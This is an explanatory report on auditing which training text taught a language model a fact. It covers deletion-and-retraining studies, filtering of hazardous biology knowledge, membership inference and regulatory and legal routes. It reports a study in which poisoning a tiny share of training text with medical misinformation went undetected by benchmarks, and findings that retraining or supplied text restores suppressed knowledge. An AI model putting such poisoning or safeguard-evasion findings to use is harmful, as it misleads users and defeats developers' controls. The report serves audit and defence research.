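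For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Some of the same sentences were among the 22% that had no proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the high ranking of these fragments to scaling all gradients to length 1, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight. A few sentences expressed the right relation but about other entities, such as "capital of" with the wrong country.

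The same methods did much better on some points of grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten retrieved examples contained the construction that the researchers had deleted. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", only 30% did, although deleting sentences with such pronouns had cut accuracy from 75.0% to 49.9%. Retrieval can therefore be poor for grammar as well as for facts, even when deletion has a large effect.

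### Bad rankings or indirect learning?

One explanation for the results on facts is that the methods are inaccurate. The verbless fragments and the podcast about comics support this. Each method simplifies the curvature, compresses the gradients and covers only the end of training, and any of these steps could lower the rank of the sentence that taught the model the fact.

The other explanation is that models learn facts partly from text that doesn't state them. Sentences that name only one of a fact's two entities are far more common than sentences that name both, and a model can learn from them which answers are likely. This would also help explain why so many facts survived the deletion.

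The 66% figure isn't enough to choose between them. Sindlinger and colleagues had also deleted many sentences that named only one entity, and some facts may have disappeared because of those deletions. But they counted a retrieval as successful only if the sentence named both entities. Retrieving a sentence that mentions only Paris would count as a failure, even if the model had needed that sentence to learn where Paris is.

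The experiment was also small. The largest model had 356 million weights, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, although influence scores are sensitive to the choice of seed. The TrackStar results suggest that a larger model might rely more on direct statements, but repeating the experiment with one would take a lot of computing time. The original took 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs.

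A more direct test would be to delete only the highly ranked sentences that name one entity and train again. If the model lost the fact more often than after deleting the same number of random sentences that name one entity, the highly ranked sentences would be real causes. Ruis and colleagues ran a similar check on fine-tuning data. Removing the most influential documents lowered a model's accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random, but the tasks tested reasoning and reading comprehension, not recall of facts from pre-training.

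## Changing the training text and training again

The only way to confirm that a passage taught a model a fact is to change the text and train again, because questions, probes and searches don't let the auditor control what goes into training.

Results can still be hard to interpret. When Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they could find that named both halves of a fact, their models still recalled more than half of the facts they had recalled before. Two other studies, on different models, had similar results and looked more closely at what the deletions had left behind.

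### Replaying a short stretch of training

Training a model from scratch for each question is expensive, so Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated only a small part of the training. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The training text is public, in its original order, and so are copies of the models saved partway through training, so anyone can load a saved copy, change the next batch of documents and continue training with the original settings.

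They looked for facts that a model had just learned, such as the capital of France. A fact qualified if the model ranked the right answer first for the first time at the end of a stretch of training and kept doing so at later checks. They then returned to the start of that stretch, replaced the documents that mentioned both France and Paris with unrelated ones, and trained again for 500 steps (150 for the larger model). In a harsher version, they replaced every document that mentioned either name.

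Replacing the documents that contained both names changed 0.5–4.7% of the batch. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that contained either name stopped the model from learning those facts at all, but changed 17.3–43.7% of the batch. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so this larger replacement had not caused general damage to the model.

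The researchers also tried to make models learn facts sooner by moving up documents that contained both names from the next stretch of training. Accuracy rose in every case but never reached 100%, although the original model had learned all these facts by the end of that next stretch. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that adding relevant documents doesn't guarantee learning and that removing them doesn't always prevent it.

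The conclusion about removal is less surprising given that the replay left all earlier training unchanged, so a model could already have been close to learning a fact when the changed stretch began. Nadkarni and colleagues list this among the possible explanations, along with chains of documents that link the two names indirectly. Even if a model still learns a fact after 500 altered steps, it might not learn it in a full training run on altered text.

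Exam questions often have no pair of names to search for, so the researchers used BM25 (the keyword formula) and an embedding search to pick 1,000 documents per question, then replaced those documents. The table gives the accuracy on questions that the models had just learned to answer. Always choosing the most common answer would score 25–28%.

| Weights and test | Original text | BM25's documents replaced | Embedding search's documents replaced |
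|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| 1 billion, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| 1 billion, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| 7 billion, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| 7 billion, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| 7 billion, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

The documents BM25 picked mattered more in all six comparisons. This is better evidence for keyword search than its success at finding passages that state a fact, because the model learned less without these documents. The study didn't test gradient methods, so it doesn't show whether TrackStar would have picked documents that mattered even more.

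The column for the original text shows how much scores can vary by chance. The researchers chose questions that the model answered correctly at this point in training, so an exact replay should have scored 100%, but the actual scores were 78–90%. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute such differences between identical runs to noise from splitting the computation across many processors, and they repeated each run three or five times to allow for it. An auditor who trained one model with the Oasis pages and one without could easily mistake this noise for the effect of the pages.

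### Deleting 500 facts from a Persian corpus

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, ran much longer training on a whole corpus. They continued training an English model with 572 million weights on about 60 billion tokens of Persian to find out how many facts it would carry over from English. To measure that, they first had to make sure that the model couldn't learn the same facts from the Persian text.

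The researchers chose 500 facts, such as Einstein's place of death, and prepared several versions of the Persian text. In one, they deleted every sentence that named both the subject and the object of a fact. In another, they deleted every sentence that named the subject. In a third, they replaced those sentences with neutral filler that also named the subject. For comparison, they also deleted random sentences that named neither a subject nor an object.

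| Persian training text | Text removed | Persian accuracy, hard options | Persian accuracy, random options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| No sentences with both names | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| No sentences with the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Filler sentences for the subject | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

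Deleting every mention of the subjects lowered accuracy from 46.6% to 32.4%. Deleting almost as much text at random left accuracy unchanged, so the drop came from losing the sentences about the subjects, not from having a smaller corpus.

The two accuracy columns use different wrong answers. Each question has five possible answers, and the model's choice is the one that makes the most probable sentence, averaged over five wordings. The random wrong answers come from other facts of the same kind, so an Iranian writer's birthplace might appear with four cities outside Iran. The hard wrong answers resemble the right one. For the writer, they would be other Iranian cities. For a question about a country's capital, they include the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours.

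The choice of options can reverse a conclusion. Oji and colleagues looked at facts with Persian-related subjects that the model answered correctly in English. After they had deleted every Persian sentence naming the subjects, the model got 55.2% of these right in Persian with random options, but only 25.0% with hard ones. Guessing would give 20%. Even the English model, with no Persian training, managed 44.2% with random options, compared with 29.2% with hard ones. Someone who used only random options would have concluded that most of these facts had crossed from English, when the model was probably matching Persian names with Persian places. (The 25.0% rests on only about 24 facts, judging by the model's English score, so it is a rough figure.)

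Deleting the sentences with both names was not enough. Accuracy was 40.0% after that deletion and 32.4% after deleting all mentions of the subject, with the same English training in both cases. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model picked up the facts across sentence boundaries, for example when one sentence names Einstein and the next says that he died in Princeton.

They also point to facts that the model got wrong in English, which it is unlikely to have carried over. Its Persian accuracy on these facts was 30.1% after the milder deletion and 24.4% after the full one, close to the English model's 24.1%. Each figure covers only about 240 facts, so the six-point drop could be due to chance. The drop over all 500 facts, from 200 right answers to 162, is more convincing.

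Accuracy fell to 28.0% with the filler sentences, even though they kept the Persian spelling of each name in the training text, which should have helped the model connect the name with what it had learned in English. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model formed a shallow Persian version of each subject from the repetitive filler, or that the repetition itself did harm. Either way, replacement text can have effects of its own, so an experiment that swaps text also needs a control for them.

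Some knowledge carried over from English to Persian. With every Persian mention of the subjects removed, the model still gave correct answers in Persian for 39.9% of the facts it got right in English, compared with 27.5% for the English model. The rate was only slightly above the English model's baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, but reached 46–51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. A developer who deletes a well-known fact from the training text in one language may therefore leave it partly available through another, even if the two languages use different scripts. Larger models and other language pairs may behave differently.

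### Removing a whole subject

A developer worried about dangerous knowledge would want to remove a whole subject, since no list of single facts could cover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with documents on the subject and some without.

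Their filter first flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a list of technical terms. The strictest version dropped all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main corpus. In another version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last stage of training, which cut the share dropped there from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Some of the remaining text was repeated for the filtered models so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

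The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues first dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they left out the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

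Without the list, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. On the repaired multiple-choice test, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models that the researchers had treated after training to suppress the subject. The researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge.

The results after further training are more useful for an audit. Deeb and Roger had shown that retraining a model after unlearning often brings the facts back. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the suppressed ones.

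The researchers also trained both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazardous subject. One of the suppression methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Its effect wore off quickly during this training, while the filtered models' scores didn't improve. The simplest explanation is that the suppressed models still had the knowledge in their weights and the filtered models had little to recover. The two kinds had looked similar when the researchers only asked them questions, so a short round of unrelated training is a useful extra test when a developer claims to have removed knowledge from a model.

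Filtering the training text does not stop a model from using a fact that is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the abstract before the question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. A filtered model with a search engine could therefore give answers that its weights don't contain.

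The experiment also provides limited evidence about facts. WMDP-Bio measures knowledge related to building a weapon, not whether a model could help someone build one. Because the filter removed about one in twelve documents, the results can't show which document taught the unfiltered model a particular answer.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to remove the remaining knowledge by training on falsified biology texts. This failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test, and that their texts, falsified one at a time, didn't form a coherent set of false beliefs.

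### Planting facts about invented people

An experimenter who adds invented facts to the training text knows every passage that states them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. Allen-Zhu and Li also used invented biographies to estimate how much a model can store.

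They trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach them the question format, and asked about the other half. A right answer had to come from the biography, because the model had seen no questions about that person. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses the method, adds that the facts in its biographies can't be inferred from one another, so a right answer can't be the result of reasoning.

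The text about each person always contained the same six facts. Only the wording and the order of the sentences varied.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and random orders | 96.6% |

A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly and still fail the questions. A larger model, with 682 million weights, still couldn't answer them after 1,350 passes over the same text. In the terms used for WikiProfile, the model had encoded the facts but couldn't recall them.

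Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. They ran the model on a biography and tried to read the person's employer from its activations at different points in the text. With one biography per person, a probe got the employer right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned that someone born on this date, in this town, who studied this subject at this university, works for Meta. A question that gives only the name contains none of those details. The birth date was the exception, with 33% of answers right, because it always came straight after the name.

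When the training text had five biographies per person, reworded and with the facts in shuffled order, the probe could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. The employer no longer came in a fixed place after the other facts, so the name was the only reliable clue to it, and the model had learned to connect each fact with the person.

An auditor's search report should give the number of distinct wordings as well as the number of copies. Fifty copies of one Oasis biography may teach a model to recite the biography, but five pages that tell the story in different words may do more to help it answer a question about the first gig. In Yandex's experience, rewriting pages also worked better than repeating them.

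Two other results complicate the rule. Rewording the biographies of only some people, whom the researchers call celebrities, also raised accuracy for the rest. When the training text combined one biography of each person with questions about half of them from the start, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%. Real training text contains many questions and many people described in varied wording, so the 9.7% accuracy is a worst case, and a model trained on the web may well be able to use a fact that appeared in only one wording.

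In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) asked models reverse questions, such as who was born on a given date in Princeton. Accuracy was almost zero, regardless of model size or training method, unless the training text gave the facts before the name. Calderon and colleagues' 13 models did much better on reverse questions, but they had trained on the web, where many facts appear in both orders. OpenAI's GPT-4, also trained on web text, named the right celebrity from a birth date, birthplace and occupation 42% of the time, but gave the celebrity's birth date 99% of the time.

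The models trained on text about invented people could fail when a question changed slightly. They could give a full birth date but struggled to give the year alone, and they couldn't answer whether someone was born in an even-numbered month without first writing down the month. So an auditor should ask for a fact in the form the training text uses before deciding that the model lacks it.

A model can learn false facts in the same way, even from a very small share of its training text. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced a small part of the Pile with medical misinformation. Changing 0.001% of the training tokens, which would be 10 million tokens in a corpus of a trillion, made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. On the usual medical benchmarks, these models scored as well as models trained on clean text. Screening their answers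 against a database of known medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

The benchmarks presumably missed the errors because they cover a broad range of medicine and only a few claims had changed. A good overall score is therefore almost no evidence about any single fact. The result is consistent with the failed attempt in *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues were trying to remove information a model had already learned, which is harder than getting it to repeat something false. Davidson and colleagues' models, for example, learned a new answer but kept confirming the old one.

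### Keeping facts outside the weights

Zhao and colleagues tested a different change by training models to look facts up in a database. Most of the facts stay in the training text, but the training no longer rewards the model for memorising them. The newer version of the paper, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026), explains how this works and measures how much factual knowledge still gets into the weights.

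Before training, a language model goes through the corpus and inserts a lookup ahead of each fact. The Oasis sentence would become "Oasis played their first gig at [Oasis, first gig venue → the Boardwalk] the Boardwalk". The training error is

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to token xₜ after the tokens before it. The factor mₜ is 0 for the value inside the brackets and 1 for nearly everything else. The model therefore learns to write the query, "Oasis, first gig venue", but training does not penalise it for failing to predict the value that the database returns.

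The second "Boardwalk", after the brackets, still counts towards the error, but the answer is already in the text, so the model only has to copy it. Suppose the model gives "Boardwalk" a probability p of 0.01 without the lookup and 0.95 with it (both figures are invented). The lookup then reduces the pull on that word's score, 1 − p, from 0.99 to 0.05, or about twentyfold, and most of the remaining pull teaches the model to copy.

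When the finished model writes a query, a program searches the database for the closest entry and inserts its value. If no entry is close enough, the lookup fails, and an auditor can see this. The table compares models with 382 million weights trained on the same Wikipedia text. FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx measures how well the model completes short statements, and PopQA measures how well it answers questions about obscure facts.

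| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| With lookups | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| With lookups, database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% | – |

The database more than doubled this small model's scores on biographies and obscure facts, without any loss on general language tests. The new scores were close to those of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, which scored 34.0% on FactScore and 60.5% on T-REx.

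The last row matters most for an audit. With the database off, the model still scored 38.5% on T-REx, about three-quarters of the ordinary model's score, and nearly matched the ordinary model on FactScore. This suggests that a good deal of knowledge had entered the weights, or that the scores partly reflect things other than knowledge.

Both are probably true. To pass one T-REx item, a model must complete the statement that Jaideep Sahni, born in 1968, "is an Indian" with "actor", which it could guess. The test also accepts the right word if it is among the model's first five predictions. But the mask covers only facts that the annotating model identified and could write as an entity, a relation and a value. Other facts enter the weights as usual. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains.

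They have better evidence that the mask works where it applies. When they trained a model on facts about invented authors, its error on the masked values stayed high, while in ordinary training it fell quickly. They then deleted the database entries for 5% of these authors. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never trained on those authors, and the model lost none of its other abilities.

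This case is easy because the authors are invented, so facts about them can't have reached the weights by another route. Napoleon's birthplace could have reached them through a sentence that the annotator missed. Someone who deletes the birthplace's row from the database should therefore switch the database off and test the model with hard answer options before reporting that the fact is gone.

The design also has drawbacks. It requires annotating the whole corpus, and the lookups add tokens to both training and use. Zhao and colleagues pre-trained on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which is far tidier than the web, and it is unclear how well the annotation would work on Yandex's 17.5 trillion.

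### What it would cost to test one fact

By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes about six operations per weight per token. For one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, that is about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or 16,000 GPU-hours if each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second. The first training stage of Yandex's model would take about 220,000 GPU-hours, counting only the 3 billion weights used for each token. Because results vary between identical runs, a careful auditor might want five runs with the Oasis pages and five without. Those ten runs would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours to answer one question about one band.

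This is why the clearest causal evidence about facts comes from models with a few hundred million weights, or from a few hundred steps of a larger model's training. These results may not carry over to the largest models. Large models learn more from fewer mentions, so a single passage missed by a deletion might affect them more than it would the models in these studies. They also have more related knowledge from which to guess, so their accuracy might stay high even after a complete deletion.

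Testing many facts together reduces the number of training runs needed. Oji and colleagues removed 500 facts at a time. An experimenter could extend this by training ten models, each without the passages for a different random half of the 500 facts. Each fact would then be missing from about five models and present in the rest. Ten runs would cover all 500 facts, but with so few models to compare for each fact, only large effects would be detectable. The facts would also have to be unrelated, because Sindlinger and colleagues found that deleting the text about one fact can change the answer to another.

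A short replay takes less compute when the audit concerns a single fact. It requires saved copies of the model from partway through training, the internal state of the training algorithm at those points, and the documents in their original order. A developer could routinely keep all of these. Without them, an auditor can only fine-tune the finished model on the Oasis pages, which may show that the pages can teach the fact but can't show that the model originally learned it from them.

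## Auditing when the weights or the training text are closed

Most leading companies publish neither their models' weights nor their training text. An outside auditor can still question the model, but can't search that text, trace gradients or retrain the model. The auditor can also try to infer from the model's predictions whether it was trained on a particular text, or use the law to get information from the developer.

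### Inferring whether a text was in the training data

The first approach is called membership inference, and a text that was in the training data is a "member". It relies on the fact that a model usually predicts a text slightly better after training on it. The auditor measures the model's average loss over the text's T tokens:

L(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A low loss alone means little, because some texts are easy to predict for any model. The auditor therefore needs an estimate of what the loss would have been without training on the text, which usually comes from a second "reference" model:

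score = loss in the reference model − loss in the audited model

Suppose a fan page about Oasis has a loss of 3.10 in the reference model and 3.00 in the audited one, while a standard copyright notice has losses of 1.51 and 1.50. The notice has the lower loss, but the fan page has the higher score (reference loss minus audited loss), 0.10 against 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the auditor would conclude that the model had trained on the fan page and not on the notice. If a chatbot returns text without probabilities, the auditor can't calculate the score.

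Researchers usually report a membership test's AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five such tests on models with up to 12 billion weights trained on the Pile. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except computer code.

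Duan and colleagues gave two main reasons for the weak results. The models had seen most texts only about once among an enormous number of others, so each text left little trace. Texts used in training also shared a lot of wording with texts that weren't. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles held back from training occurred somewhere in the training text. Duan and colleagues attributed the better results in earlier studies to comparing old texts used in training with newer texts that weren't, which a test can tell apart by their subject matter.

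### Stronger tests

Those results left open whether the tests were too weak or training had left too little trace to detect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this with LiRA, a test that needs much more compute. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a set of web documents. For a given document, LiRA compares the audited model's loss with the losses of the models that trained on it and of those that did not, then calculates how much better the audited model's loss fits the first group.

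With 128 reference models per test, and each model trained in one pass through the amount of text recommended for its size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The largest model's AUC was 0.553. The test did better under other training conditions. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC was 0.753 after one pass through a smaller set of about a million documents, and 0.797 after ten passes through the recommended amount. But changing only the random order of training could flip many verdicts on individual documents.

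*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that came closer to how developers train a model for release. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an Ai2 model with about 1 billion weights. They inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. Ai2's own run served as the control, since it used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions.

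The main results cover 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one of each pair inserted once.

| Reference model | AUC | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | – |
| Ai2's model before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Ai2's own run | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the best reference, the test caught only 3.8% of members at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. If an auditor screened 100,000 documents, 200 of which were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 998. Setting a separate threshold for each source raised the share caught to 16.5%, mostly because short posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were easier to detect. Repetition also made detection much easier. The test caught 79% of scientific papers inserted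 eight times, though that figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

The last column of the table shows how many pairs an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a whole collection, at the usual 5% significance level. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues had already argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference works on language models only when it combines many documents. A newspaper could therefore have a reasonable case that a model trained on its archive, even with no case for any single article. But it would need similar articles that the model had certainly not seen. It would also need a reference model trained on nearly the same data, and nobody outside the company has one for a closed model.

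In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report somewhat better results without a reference model. They tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models of four sizes, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. Banaei and colleagues point out that the study matched members and non-members for quality, date and vocabulary but not for difficulty, so some of the apparent success may come from members being easier to predict. The results also depended on the mix of texts, since school mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other material. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, so poorly chosen non-members could badly distort an audit.

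### Why a high score isn't proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better tests would not solve the problem. To convince a judge, an auditor has to show that the test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it rarely flags text the model was not trained on. The auditor therefore needs to know how the same model would have scored the text if it had not trained on it. For a closed model, nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training data or can afford to repeat the training, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

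Auditors often estimate this false-positive rate from texts published after the model's training data ends. Those texts differ from older ones in subject and style, so a low rate on them is weak evidence of a low rate on texts like the one in dispute. Others suggest comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have picked Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, news and fan pages about him.

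Banaei and colleagues found a similar effect. Scientific papers that they had not inserted became easier to predict by 0.042 per token because the model had trained on other papers. Inserting a paper added only another 0.023. Without matched papers for comparison, an auditor could easily mistake the improvement from training on other papers for the effect of inserting a paper.

Their experiment also shows that researchers can measure the false-positive rate when the developer publishes the data, the training recipe and intermediate versions of the model. Zhang and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for closed models, where auditors most need the test.

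They accept some kinds of evidence, including a "canary", a meaningless string chosen at random and hidden in a page before publication. Suppose a fan site picks one of 1,000 possible strings and publishes it. If the model later gives that string the lowest loss of all 1,000, the chance of this happening without training on the string is at most 1 in 1,000:

false-positive rate ≤ k / N

Here N is the number of possible strings and k is the lowest rank that the auditor accepts as a match. The calculation works because nobody quotes or discusses a meaningless string, so publishing it doesn't affect other pages. But the site has to plant the string before the developer collects the page, so this method can't help with texts already in a corpus. A match would also show only that the model trained on the string, not that it learned where Oasis first played from the same page.

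### A text is not a fact

Even a perfect membership test couldn't establish whether a model has learned a particular fact, because a model may not learn the facts on a page it trained on, or may learn them elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI and offered ChatGPT's summaries of their books as evidence. The model could have produced those summaries after training on Wikipedia articles about the books, without training on the books themselves.

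Rewording causes the opposite problem. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in texts from the training data, the tests often classified them as non-members with more confidence than real non-members. If the fan page changed "played their first gig" to "made their live debut", the fact would be the same but the test might no longer classify the page as a member. An auditor who compares the model's loss on "the Boardwalk" with its loss on "the Haçienda" in the same sentence is testing whether the model knows the fact, not whether any page was in the training data.

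Getting a model to reproduce a long passage word for word seems to be much better evidence of membership in the training text, and Zhang and colleagues accept it if the passage is long and unpredictable enough. But this method detects only some members. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 of which were. Even the easiest member to extract would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens exactly right.

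A successful completion doesn't prove that the exact passage was in the training text either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected 50-token passages that a model could finish correctly from the first 25 tokens, and found 151,598 for the model with 1.6 billion weights. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training text and trained again from scratch.

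The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. Liu and colleagues searched for the source of a random sample of the completed passages and found a near-copy every time, with small differences such as punctuation or a changed word. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models completed only about 1%. Most of the passages they could still complete were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals.

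Someone could deliberately train a model to complete a text that a search of its training text would miss. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models could not have seen and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing every second token with a random one. After fine-tuning on the copies, even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original. A search of its training text for any two consecutive tokens of the original would have found only chance matches.

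For a publisher, a near-copy may be as objectionable as an exact one, so a completed passage is still useful evidence.

### The European summary of training content

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries.

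According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company must say roughly how much data it used and name the main datasets. For web pages, it must describe its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), say when they ran, and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies have lighter duties. A company only has to describe its other sources, which can include conversations with users and text written by other models.

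If a summary like this lists a public dataset that infini-gram has indexed, an auditor can search that part of the training text for the Boardwalk. But the template calls for domains rather than pages. A large news site would be on the list, but the list wouldn't show whether a particular article was collected or passed the company's filters. A company that took pages from 10 million domains could also leave 9 million unnamed, probably including a small fan site with the only account of the gig.

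The timetable also leaves a gap for older models. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when it took effect, according to Spain's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025).

### Complaints about false personal facts

People can also use data-protection law to ask about facts concerning themselves. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people rights to see and correct their own. The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rights in two complaints against OpenAI.

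The first complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. He asked OpenAI to tell him what data it held about him and to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date but could block answers to prompts containing his name, which would also block everything else about him. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not properly answered the request to see his data. It asked the regulator to investigate, order OpenAI to comply and impose a fine.

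OpenAI's reply left the cause of the error unknown. The wrong date might have come from a web page, from confusion with somebody else or from a guess, and there may have been no stored date to correct. Blocking the name would hide the wrong date in all three cases without showing what caused it.

The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, was about a much more serious error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust the model.

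OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that adding web search had since improved accuracy. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. Both could be right, because a model that reads news pages before answering may no longer repeat a story that its weights still make likely. To test for this, an auditor would have to ask the question with search switched off.

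Austria's regulator passed the birth-date complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish regulator was still handling it when noyb filed the Norwegian complaint almost a year later. By then, neither complaint had produced a ruling on whether a company must be able to correct a single fact in a model.

### Searching the training data under court supervision

A lawsuit can give plaintiffs access to closed training text. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other newspapers brought similar claims. To let the publishers look for their articles, OpenAI gave their lawyers and experts access to its training data on virtual machines, which are computers that people operate remotely. The publishers ran their own search programs on these machines and saved the results there.

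In November 2024, the publishers' lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on the search since the start of the month. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but not the folder structure or the original file names. The lawyers said they couldn't use the recovered files without these to show where the articles had gone into OpenAI's models. They had to repeat about a week of work. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional.

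OpenAI disputed this account. It said that a change the publishers had requested to the machine's settings had caused the problem, and that the affected drive was meant only for temporary storage. It also said there was no reason to think any files had been lost.

Whoever was at fault, the publishers were relying on machines that the other side controlled. An auditor in the same position should keep a separate record of every query, the version of the data searched and the location of each match. The arrangement would be far too expensive for someone who only wants to correct one wrong birth date. It gives access to the training text but doesn't explain the model's answers, so it has the same limits as any other text search.

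### Reasons for keeping the data closed

Developers can reasonably say that their choice of data is a trade secret. Yandex worked hard to find and rewrite factual pages, and a competitor could copy the result. The AI Act takes this into account and calls for a broad summary rather than a technically detailed one. However, someone auditing a single fact doesn't need the whole corpus. A developer could let outsiders search for a phrase and see only the number of matches and a few short extracts. An independent inspector would still have to check that the index covered the final training text. Otherwise, outsiders would have to trust the developer that a count of zero meant the phrase was absent.

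Privacy is a stronger argument against publishing a corpus, because web pages contain addresses, medical details and other information that people may since have removed. But it is a poor reason for refusing to tell someone what the corpus contains about them, if the developer verifies their identity.

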